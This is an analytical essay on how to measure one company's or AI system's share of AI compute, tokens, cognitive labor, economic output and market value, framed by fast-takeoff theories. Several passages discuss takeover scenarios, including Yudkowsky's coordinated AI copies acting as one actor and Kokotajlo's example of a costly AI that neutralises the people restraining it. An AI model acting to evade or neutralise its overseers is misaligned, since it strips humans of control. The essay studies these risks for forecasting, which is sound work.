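Servers cut the cost of rereading by caching, which stores the results of earlier reading so the chips don't have to repeat the work. On OpenRouter, an uncached input token costs on average nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a cached one. A provider could therefore lead the world in tokens mainly because its customers' agents reread a lot of cached text.

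Weighting tokens by price corrects for some of this. Open-weight models had 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in late November, but closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, received nearly three-quarters of the spending, so the average closed-model token cost about ten times as much. DeepSeek leads in tokens, but on 30 November Google's models drew more spending than Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, as EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports.

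Spending is an imperfect measure too. Prices include profit, and a laboratory's internal use may have no price. It also leaves out free use, even though two of the ten leading entries in OpenRouter's September ranking were free versions of models.

A third option is to weight tokens by the compute they require. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter in use. In the invented example below, Provider A serves a small, cheap model and Provider B serves a large, expensive one.

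| In one month | Provider A | Provider B | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 900 trillion | 100 trillion | 90% | 10% |
| Price per million tokens | $0.10 | $3 | | |
| Spending | $90 million | $300 million | 23% | 77% |
| Parameters in use | 30 billion | 200 billion | | |
| Operations (tokens × parameters × 2) | 54 × 10²⁴ | 40 × 10²⁴ | 57% | 43% |

Provider A serves nine times as many tokens as Provider B, but earns less than a third of the revenue and uses somewhat more of the compute. Caching could reverse the compute ranking. If 80% of A's tokens were cached input that needed almost no new calculation, and none of B's were, A's compute would fall to about 10.8 × 10²⁴ operations and its share of the compute to 21%.

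Compute is probably the best of the three weights for measuring locality, because it includes free and internal use and can be compared directly with a company's chips. But it penalises efficiency, so a company that learned to do the same work with half the compute would seem to have shrunk.

### Developer or server?

The company that develops a model often isn't the one that serves it, meaning runs it for users. For example, Microsoft's cloud serves OpenAI's models, and the menu in OpenAI's *Changelog* also lists Amazon's and Google's clouds as places to use them. OpenRouter works with 131 companies that run models, and several of them may offer the same one. An American company can download DeepSeek's model and serve it from American chips, so Akimitsu's figure of 66% for Chinese developers doesn't mean that Chinese companies ran 66% of the traffic.

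A locality measure should credit whoever could turn the work to its own purposes. For a closed model, that is usually the developer, which decides how to train it, what it will refuse to do and who may use it. A cloud company that hosts the model can cut off its supply of chips but can't normally retrain it for its own use. For an open-weight model, the measure should credit the company that runs the model. DeepSeek can't switch off or alter the copies that other companies run, and may not know they exist. OpenRouter's ranking therefore overstates DeepSeek's control, though it may be a fair guide to the company's influence on what others build.

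The answer changes if the actor is the AI system itself, as in Yudkowsky's scenario. Copies of a model that shared a goal and could coordinate might act together. In that case, all of the model's tokens would count toward one actor, even if a hundred companies served them.

Modified models complicate the choice because they may have two developers. Longpre and colleagues consider it valid to credit either the original developer or the one who adapted the model, but which one is credited can matter a great deal. Among models created in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models, had the most Hugging Face downloads, with 16.4% compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account.

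### What companies would have to disclose

A usable world share would require every large server to report its tokens for the same month. If only servers reported, each token would count once, even when a request had passed through a router. If they also named each model's developer, anyone could add up the same tokens by developer.

The reports would need to separate cached input, new input, visible output and hidden reasoning, and to list internal use apart from customers' use. They would also need to include the chip-hours each model used, so that analysts could weight tokens by compute. Companies would probably resist publishing chip-hours for each model, because they would reveal much about its size and cost, but an auditor could collect the figures in confidence and publish only the shares. To make tokenisers comparable, every developer could run the same sample of prose and code through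 its own tokeniser and publish the token count.

People who run open-weight models on their own machines wouldn't report anything, but the number of chips outside the reporting companies would limit how much work those models could be doing. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle own most of the world's AI compute, so reports from them and from the developers that rent their chips would cover most of it.

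## Can one actor's share of AI cognitive labor be measured?

AI cognitive labor is the candidate measure closest to the subject of takeoff theories. Designing better machines drives Good's intelligence explosion, and innovation is one of Hanson's key tasks. Both are forms of cognitive labor, and chips and tokens matter to these arguments only because they let an actor do more of it.

Nobody directly observes an actor's share of AI cognitive labor. Economists can add up human labor in hours and roughly adjust for quality by weighting each hour by its wage. An hour is not a standard unit of AI labor, because an AI system's owner can run it faster or in more copies, and the work it does for its own developer has no wage or price. An outsider can at best estimate the share from its components.

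### Building the estimate

For each actor, the estimate multiplies three quantities:

labor = inference compute × software efficiency × quality weight

Software efficiency is how much work the actor's models get out of each unit of compute. The quality weight is how much that work is worth compared with the same amount of work from a reference system. An actor's share is its product divided by the sum of all actors' products.

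Inference compute is the easiest of the three to estimate, but even this requires knowing how each company divides its chips. Epoch AI infers from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, or 40% of the total. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports an estimate that less than a third of it went to serving customers. These figures give a lower bound on Anthropic's inference, because a research budget also pays for running models, for example as coding agents.

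A company can also change how it divides its compute between training and inference. Suppose an actor has 10% of the world's running AI compute and uses a third of it for inference, while everyone else uses half of theirs. Its share of inference compute is 0.033 / (0.033 + 0.45), or about 7%. If it stopped training and ran models on all of its chips, its share would rise to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or 18%, without adding any chips. Some evidence suggests that companies can move compute quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) shows that the chips assigned to Astra-class models in one group of training workloads fell by 59% in a week, and that other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. But those chips switched between models, and moving chips from training to inference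 might take longer.

Software efficiency is harder to estimate. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) counts it as part of effective compute, so one training operation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. The same method works for inference. Suppose an actor has 15% of the world's inference compute and gets three times as much work out of each unit as everybody else. Its labor is 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 and everybody else's is 0.85, so its share is 0.45 / 1.30, or about 35%. To do half of the work, it would need to be 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7, times as efficient as everybody else.

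The example assumes that everybody else is equally inefficient, which overstates the leader's share. If close rivals hold 25% of inference compute and their software is as good as the leader's, they do 0.75 units of work. The remaining 60% of the compute does 0.60 units, so the total is 1.80 and the leader's share falls to 25%. The leader's share depends on its advantage over the average of everyone else, and strong rivals raise that average.

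An analyst setting the quality weight can easily count the same advantage twice. If the leader's model finishes a job in one attempt and other models need three, the analyst can record this as greater efficiency or as higher quality, but not both. The weight should cover only results that weaker systems couldn't produce even with more compute, such as certain proofs or chip designs. In the 35% example, a modest guess about quality is enough to push the leader past half, because doubling the value of its work raises its share to 0.90 / 1.75, or 51%.

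### Digital workers

Economic models of AI face the same problem, and some solve it by converting AI into equivalent workers. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth by Epoch AI, separates the range of tasks AI can do from the amount of labor available for each. More compute widens the range by making AI more capable, and also increases the number of "digital worker" equivalents available for tasks already automated. Davidson makes a similar distinction. In his terms, AI can "readily automate" a fifth of the world's cognitive tasks only if it is good enough to do them and there is enough compute to run a replacement for every person now doing them.

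The number of digital workers therefore depends on the task, and a figure such as "a million digital workers" means little without one. Suppose a company's inference chips perform 10²¹ useful operations a second. If matching one person at routine programming takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, the company has a million digital programmers. If matching one person at designing experiments takes 10¹⁷, it has 10,000 digital experimenters. It has no digital workers for tasks its models can't do.

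*GATE* can't show how these workers are divided among companies, because it models one benevolent planner who invests on behalf of the whole economy, partly to avoid arbitrary assumptions about the structure of the AI market. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the fixed list of tasks is a simplification, because new tasks may appear and tasks may depend on one another in complicated ways. This matters for locality because a company could have most of the world's digital workers and still depend on somebody else for a task its workers can't do.

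### Can many weak systems replace a strong one?

Adding up digital workers assumes that enough weak ones can do the work of a strong one, which is true for some jobs. Suppose a strong model solves a certain kind of problem half the time, a weak one solves it 5% of the time, and answers are easy to check. If the weak model's attempts are independent, it has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 tries. Those 14 runs can then replace one run of the strong model, and if each uses a fourteenth as much compute as the strong model's run, the two models are equally efficient.

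The exchange rate gets much worse for long jobs. Suppose a job has many steps and one mistake ruins it, and that the strong model gets each step right 99% of the time and the weak model 95%.

| Steps in the job | Strong model's chance of success | Weak model's chance of success | Weak attempts needed to match one strong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% | about 3 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | about 77 |
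| 200 | 13% | 0.004% | about 4,100 |

The models don't change between the rows, but the number of weak attempts that equal one strong attempt rises more than a thousandfold. Real agents can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, so the true decline is probably less steep. But the table also assumes somebody can recognise the one success among thousands of failures. If nobody can, as with a research plan that takes a year to test, extra attempts may not help at all.

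Some evidence suggests that many agents working in parallel can do well when a result is easy to score. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents closed 97% of a performance gap in a research problem, while two people closed 23%. But the experiment compared agents with people, so it doesn't show that many weaker agents could have matched a few stronger ones.

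Suppose that only the best systems can do the tasks that decide a takeoff. In the next table, actor A is the earlier one with 15% of inference compute and a threefold efficiency advantage. A rival, B, has 10% of the compute and the same efficiency as everyone except A, but its models are as capable as A's.

| Value of A's and B's work, relative to the same amount of everyone else's | A's labor | B's labor | Everyone else's labor | A's share |
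|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Twice as much | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 49% |
| Ten times as much | 4.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 72% |
| Only A and B can do the task | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 | 82% |
| Only A can do the task | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A's share rises from about a third to 100% although its chips and software stay the same. The change can also happen overnight, when A's new model crosses a threshold that no rival has reached, and it can reverse when rivals catch up. The last two rows also count all of A's inference, but A may run cheaper models for most of its customers. Those rows should include only the chips running its best model, which would keep A's share at 100% in the last row but lower it in the row above. Because a single number for all AI cognitive labor doesn't show these differences, it would be better to measure the share separately at each level of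 difficulty.

### Labor spent on AI research

Most AI cognitive labor doesn't directly improve AI. Two companies could do equal amounts of it while one put ten times as much of it as the other into designing its next system, the work that drives a takeoff.

Anthropic has published an estimate that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Research took more than half of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year, so if the July split was similar, AI-driven research used between 6 and 12% of all its compute. If Anthropic still had the roughly 7% of the world's running AI compute that it had at the end of 2025, that would be less than 1% of the world total. A very small part of the world's AI compute could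 therefore matter a great deal to a takeoff, and a change in that part would barely affect measures based on total compute.

OpenAI has reported that by mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. Before June, total agent time had been lower than human time. AI's share of the research labor depends on how much an hour of an agent's time is worth compared with an hour of a person's. If they were worth the same, AI was doing 3.1 / 4.1, or 76%, of the labor. If an agent's hour were worth a tenth as much, AI's share would be 24%, and if it were worth twice as much, 86%.

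Success rates help narrow this down. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates also vary widely between types of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code. If writing inference code holds up a project, having agents do four-fifths of the monitoring won't speed it up much.

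These rates also depend on what people choose to delegate. An agent's success rate will rise as researchers learn which tasks suit it, even if the agent hasn't improved, and may fall as agents get better if researchers start delegating harder tasks. OpenAI's September analysis used an AI classifier to judge success and counted only tasks with a clear outcome, which probably excludes much of the most open-ended research. People had also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so crediting the agents with all of that work would exaggerate their share.

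Spending shows how quickly use is growing. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day by the November report, which comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Udinmwen gives $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. These figures are based on the prices an outside customer would pay, and they measure how much AI the researchers consumed, not how useful it was.

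The kind of work agents do also matters. OpenAI sorted its agents' output tokens into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output grew in every phase between January and August, especially for technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total, and people still chose the direction of the research.

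Other companies' figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's best-known figure, that Claude writes 80% of its code, measures the amount of code and not its value, which varies enormously. Google's nearest figure, the token count for its internal developer tools, doesn't separate AI research from ordinary programming. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects to measuring the fraction of work that AI does at all, because having AI changes what work a company takes on. Suppose a team does 100 hours of research a week, and its agents now add charts and test programs that would have taken a person 300 hours and that nobody would have bothered to make before. AI would then be doing 75% of the team's work, even though the research may hardly have sped up.

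One alternative is to ask how much faster the staff would have to work, without AI, to get the same results. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, calls this measure serial labor acceleration and uses it in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026). The group guesses that staff would have to work about five times faster to double the pace of AI progress, since research also needs compute for experiments. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the figure is around eight. Anthropic's estimate implies something like forty, which Redwood Research finds much too high. Until somebody settles this disagreement, even a perfect measure of a company's share of research labor would be little help in predicting how quickly it could pull ahead.

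The gap between labor and progress comes from bottlenecks. If agents could instantly do everything that now takes up 75% of researchers' time, research would go at most four times faster, because the other 25% would take as long as before. This is known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web reports an example at Anthropic, where Claude now produces code so quickly that human review has become the constraint. A company that safely automated its review might gain more than one that doubled its number of agents.

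### Should the total include people?

Hanson's definition compares the leading actor with everybody else combined, including people. Leaving people out makes an actor look powerful even when AI does only a small part of the world's thinking. But including them creates a different problem, because an actor's share of all labor can then change even when its share of AI labor doesn't. In the table, A keeps the same 35% share of AI labor while AI labor grows from a tenth of human labor to ten times as much.

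| Human cognitive labor, relative to all AI labor | A's share of AI labor | A's share of AI and human labor |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much | 35% | 3% |
| The same | 35% | 17% |
| One-tenth as much | 35% | 31% |

A's share of the combined total rises tenfold, although A hasn't gained on any other AI developer. The share of AI labor is therefore better for judging whether one developer is increasing its lead over the others, and the combined share is better for judging whether that developer could outweigh the rest of the world. The two shares become nearly equal once AI does nearly all of the cognitive labor.

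An actor's share of research labor also depends on whether human researchers are counted and whose share they count toward. Suppose company A has 1,000 researchers and agents that do the work of another 500, while its rivals together have 4,000 researchers and agents that do the work of 500. A has half of the AI research labor, but if the actor is the company and its researchers are included, its share of the total is only 25% (1,500 out of 6,000). If the actor is an AI system pursuing its own goals, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, the same researchers count with everyone else, and the system's share is about 8% (500 out of 6,000).

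### What outsiders can work out

Compute estimates can roughly bound one actor's share of all AI cognitive labor. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had an estimated 11 to 15% of all running AI compute. If its share of inference compute was similar, a threefold advantage in efficiency and quality combined would have given it 27 to 35% of AI labor. To do more than half, it would have needed a six- to eightfold advantage, which seems unlikely for ordinary work, given how many chips its closest rivals had.

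The bound is much weaker for work that only the leading developers can do. OpenAI had 28% of the five leading developers' compute, so to do half of the group's labor it would have needed to get only about 2.5 times as much work from each unit of compute as the other four. A company might have an advantage that large for a few months by using a new model internally before releasing it. Outsiders can't calculate a company's share of AI research labor, because they would need to know how much inference each company devotes to research and how much useful work that inference produces. Anthropic's 12% covers only one company for one week.

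The most useful disclosure would be the compute each company needs to complete a standard task. Outside evaluators could give every company's best internal agents the same research tasks, grouped by how long they take a skilled person, and record the chip-hours used and the share of tasks completed. If an attempt takes 5 chip-hours and half of the attempts succeed, each completed task takes 10 chip-hours on average. A company that devotes a million chip-hours a day to research agents could then complete up to 100,000 such tasks a day. Dividing each company's figure by the total for all companies would give its share at each level of difficulty, without guessing separate weights for efficiency and quality. To convert chip-hours into a common unit, the evaluators would need a measure of inference hardware that covers more than peak speed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists one from November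 2026, the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

Some of the information needed to measure one actor's share may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, which would let them check the numbers. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publicly track how close they are to AI that improves itself. For now, the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out in *When AI Builds AI* (2026). Calculating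 one company's share requires figures from all the large developers for the same period, so if one refuses to publish, every company's share can remain unknown.

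## What does a company's share of economic output show?

Hanson preferred economic output as the measure in 2008, and outsiders can calculate a company's share of it far more easily than its share of cognitive labor. Public companies must publish accounts, and governments and international bodies estimate the world total. But a company's accounts contain several numbers that could be used as its output, and its share is very different depending on which one is used.

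### Revenue, value added, profit and market value

Revenue is everything customers pay a company. Value added is revenue minus what the company pays other firms for the goods and services it uses up. Profit is what remains after it has also paid its staff and its other costs. Market value is the total price of all its shares.

Gross world product is the sum of everyone's value added, so a company's share of it is the company's own value added divided by that total. Revenue counts the same work more than once. In the hypothetical chain below, a cloud company rents computers to an AI laboratory, the laboratory sells its model's answers to a software company, and the software company sells an app to the public.

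| Company | Revenue | Paid to other companies | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| AI laboratory | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Software company | $130 | $100 | $30 |
| Total | $290 | $160 | $130 |

The public spends $130, which equals total value added, while the three revenues add up to $290. Dividing the laboratory's revenue by $130 would put its share of this small economy at 77%, but it produced 31% of the value added.

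Profit is part of value added, so dividing it by gross world product doesn't double count. But profit leaves out wages and can swing wildly for reasons unrelated to production. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Of that, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that investors could convert into shares. Its operating loss, which excludes this charge, was $693 million. Leaving out pay in shares and non-cash donations as well, Anthropic made a profit of $1.6 billion.

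A company's market value is measured in dollars and gross world product in dollars per year, so dividing the first by the second gives a length of time, not a share. A company worth $1.75 trillion is worth about five days of world output.

### Doing the division

Epoch AI calculates that AI investment of nearly $1 trillion a year is almost 1% of gross world product, which puts the world total somewhat above $100 trillion. The table uses $120 trillion. Using $110 trillion instead would raise every share in it by about a tenth.

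Fast-growing companies often report annualised or run-rate revenue, which scales up revenue from a recent short period to a full year. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It had reached about $81 billion by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November and had not grown for two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

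| Quantity | Date | Annual rate | Share of $120 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue | End of 2025 | $9 billion | 0.008% |
| Anthropic, revenue | End of March 2026 | $30 billion | 0.025% |
| Anthropic, revenue minus compute | Second quarter of 2026 | $24 billion | 0.02% |
| Anthropic, revenue | End of October 2026 | $81 billion | 0.07% |
| OpenAI, revenue | End of November 2026 | $50 billion | 0.04% |
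| Nvidia, revenue | Quarter reported in November 2026 | $463 billion | 0.39% |
| Nvidia, net income | Quarter reported in November 2026 | $261 billion | 0.22% |

The row for revenue minus compute roughly estimates Anthropic's value added. In the second quarter, Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and $5.6 billion in compute costs (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). That leaves $6 billion, or $24 billion a year. Subtracting its other purchases would lower the figure.

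OpenAI's value added may have been negative. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But it made an operating loss of about $10.9 billion, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). Apart from some taxes, a company's value added equals its staff costs plus the wear on its equipment plus its operating profit. OpenAI's was therefore positive only if its staff costs and equipment wear came to more than $10.9 billion. National accountants would arrive at a higher figure, because they treat research and software that a company makes for its own use as investment and usually value it at cost. OpenAI's contribution would then probably be positive, but still a tiny fraction of a percent of economic output.

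The revenue gap between the two companies comes partly from how they record revenue. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model, and the cloud company keeps $20. The developer records $100 in revenue and a $20 cost if it reports gross, or $80 in revenue if it reports net, but its value added is the same either way. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warns that Anthropic's gross reporting inflates its headline figures relative to companies that report net.

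Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are even harder to place in the table because much of what they produce is not sold separately. It improves search results, advertisements and cloud services, and the parent company gets the revenue. If an advertising business earns $300 billion a year, crediting 5% of that to the laboratory's models gives $15 billion, while crediting 20% gives $60 billion, more than OpenAI's entire revenue. Treating the whole parent company as the actor avoids guessing this share but includes a lot of income that has little to do with frontier AI.

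None of these companies accounts for close to half of world output, the level at which an economy might be able to outgrow all others combined. But Anthropic's revenue share grew ninefold in ten months. Its quarterly revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third, to just under $17 billion. If it kept growing by 47% a quarter and the rest of the world economy stood still, it would match the rest in about five years. Its growth would have to slow well before then, because customers can't spend all their income on one supplier. To grow beyond that limit, a company would have to use its AI to produce other things itself, as Hanson imagined UberTool doing when it moved into one industry after another.

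### Income can collect at a supplier

Ranking companies by AI income would put Nvidia, a chip designer whose own models don't lead the field, far ahead of the developers whose systems might take off. In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. Its revenue was nearly seven times Anthropic's for the third quarter, and its net income of $65.3 billion was almost four times Anthropic's revenue.

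When several laboratories compete for scarce chips, they bid up the price, and much of what their customers pay passes to the suppliers of computing power. Anthropic's accounts show this happening within a few months. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, although its revenue had grown by more than $5 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its long contracts, and a $2 billion charge for matching donations.

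Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its value added. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter. If that figure is comparable with the company's accounts, revenue minus compute spending rose from $6 billion to about $7 billion, less than a fifth, while revenue rose by almost half.

A laboratory that pulled ahead might keep more of what its customers paid, because they would have no comparable alternative. Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. An increase like that could be an early sign of a widening lead, but it could also mean that a company had raised its prices or cut back on research, so it needs checking against direct comparisons of the models.

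### Would the growth come first?

Output is useful as a warning only if it changes before the decisive events happen. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that it may well not. For Kokotajlo, the key date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both the point of no return and an acceleration in world output, but perhaps different advances would cause each, with different delays. Anyone who expects the two to happen together has to explain why the AI abilities and the delays would match.

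Several of his scenarios depend on the cost of AI. A new AI ability tends to appear first in a very expensive system and become cheap later. Speeding up the whole economy probably requires AI that costs less than the workers it replaces, but gaining control of a political faction might take only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. In a longer example, a government requisitions the country's main computing centres and builds an AI that is as capable as a person and costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to change the economy much, but clever enough to neutralise the people who would have restrained it.

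Other scenarios depend on how slowly new products spread. New products need designs, tests and factories, and established companies defend their markets. Kokotajlo points out that Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, less time than many superior products take to win a market. Rival powers might also keep their best AI for themselves, so it never reaches the wider economy.

He offers European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but by the estimates he uses, world output was still close to its ancient trend and began to pick up strongly only around 1850. However, growth had already quickened in some of the conquering countries, which weakens the precedent. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. An observer tracking the leading countries separately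 would have noticed the change before it appeared in the world total.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, expects the economic effects to come before the point of no return. He describes a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which would be obvious. Kokotajlo reports Christiano's reply that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could put each generation to work, and speed up the economy, in the months or years before a much better one arrives. Kokotajlo found this helpful and accepted that Christiano's scenario is plausible, but still expected the point of no return to come first.

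Their disagreement depends largely on how quickly a new ability spreads. Anthropic's ninefold growth in ten months is some evidence for Christiano's view, since it suggests that businesses adopt AI software much faster than they adopted electric motors. But businesses may need to do more than buy AI before it raises their output. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Matthew Barnett cites the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer required costly reorganisation and could at first reduce output.

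Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* looks for signs of economic acceleration by comparing twelve US indicators with the ranges predicted from their history up to 2019. In mid-2026, seven of them, including output growth and productivity growth, gave neutral evidence, and three gave mild evidence of a takeoff. The other two, the share of income that goes to owners of capital and the share of business assets made up of software and research, gave strong evidence, but both were continuing long upward trends. The lab saw no decisive evidence of takeoff.

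These readings fit both views. Christiano expects rapid growth before the decisive period, whenever that comes, but Kokotajlo thinks it could come while the readings are still flat. A clear acceleration would be evidence of a fast takeoff, but it would not show that any one actor's share had grown.

### What output leaves out

Sales exclude the work that AI does for its own developer. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code a day as they did between 2021 and 2024. No customer pays for that code directly. National accounts include some of it as investment, but they value research at what it cost to produce. If AI let a laboratory do the same research for a tenth of the money, its measured research output could therefore fall by nine-tenths, and the figure would stay the same if the laboratory did ten times as much research on its old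 budget.

Rijo reports that Anthropic warned investors in its amended filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core business plan as getting AI to improve AI, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. A company could be close to dramatically accelerated progress while accounting for less than a tenth of a percent of world output.

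Output also omits benefits that customers receive but don't pay for. Suppose a model does a legal review that used to cost $1,000, and competition pushes the developer's price down to $10. The other $990 may appear in the customer's profits if the customer is a company. But if the customer is a person who would otherwise have gone without the review, most of the benefit may never appear in GDP. Falling prices can therefore hide growth in the amount of work an actor does, and a developer that faces strong competition will look smaller than a monopolist doing the same amount of work.

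A capability that a company holds back from sale adds nothing to its revenue, even if it would be decisive in a conflict. Safety rules can also reduce revenue. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimated 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Removing those customers sooner would have reduced Anthropic's share of output without making its models less capable.

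### Does market value give an earlier signal?

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn in future, so it could respond to a growing lead before revenue does. Anthropic ended its first day on the stock exchange, 19 November 2026, with a market value of about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion. Anthropic had about half of Nvidia's market value but only about a seventh of its quarterly revenue, which means investors expected the gap in income to narrow.

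The price implies a rough forecast of Anthropic's profit. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year and expect that in five years Anthropic will be worth 20 times its annual profit. It would then have to be worth $1.75 trillion × 1.1⁵, or about $2.8 trillion, and make a profit of about $140 billion a year. That is roughly a tenth of a percent of world output. On these assumptions, investors expected Anthropic to become enormous but remain far smaller than the rest of the world economy.

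Investors may still have given that outcome some probability. Before any discount for the wait, a 1% chance that a company will be worth $100 trillion adds $1 trillion to its expected value, the same as a certainty that it will be worth $1 trillion, so we can't tell the two apart from the price alone. Investors might also ignore a takeover scenario because they doubt it would pay them. A government could seize the company, or the company could lose control of its AI, and the shares would then be worthless however powerful the project had become. Special shares leave control of Anthropic with its founders, so outside shareholders buy a claim on income but get little say in how the company uses its power.

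Rising interest rates can also lower a company's market value even when its expected profits grow. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab explains that a coming boom should raise interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. Higher rates make distant profits worth less today, although a large enough gain in expected profits would outweigh this effect.

Market values are also noisy, especially for companies whose shares few people can trade. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* that private sales in July implied that Anthropic was worth $1.2 trillion and OpenAI $908 billion, but that almost nobody was willing to sell. On its first day of trading on the stock market, Anthropic's value reached $2.01 trillion before noon and fell by about $260 billion by the close, although its models had not changed in those hours.

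Six days later, RBC's *Капитализация Anthropic впервые после рекордного IPO упала ниже $1 трлн* (2026) reported that the company's value had fallen below $1 trillion, as investors asked whether it could earn enough to meet its commitments. With the number of shares implied by the ABC News figures, that would require a share price of about $55, down 43% from the first day's close. Either the price had fallen that far or RBC was counting fewer shares. Share counts do differ between reports. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Becomes World’s 7th Most Valuable Company After IPO* (2026) gives a fully diluted value of $1.8 trillion for the first day, which includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later.

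To calculate a company's share of total market value, an analyst would have to divide its value by that of all companies, including unlisted ones such as OpenAI, without counting stakes twice. Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, for example, so their market values already include some of Anthropic's. If one developer's share kept rising while its rivals' shares fell, that would be worth investigating. But outside investors can only price what they know about, and they may not know about a laboratory's strongest unreleased system.

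## How much is a lead of several months worth?

A capability lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. It compares the models themselves, so measuring it avoids most of the guesswork about prices, accounts and chip fleets. But a lead in months doesn't measure how much more the leader can do, which also depends on how fast capability is growing. With a three-month lead, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

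### Reading a lead off an index

To measure how far a model trails its rivals, an analyst can find the first day a rival's model matched its score and count the days since. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Progress Index, in which the company Artificial Analysis combines results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one score. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

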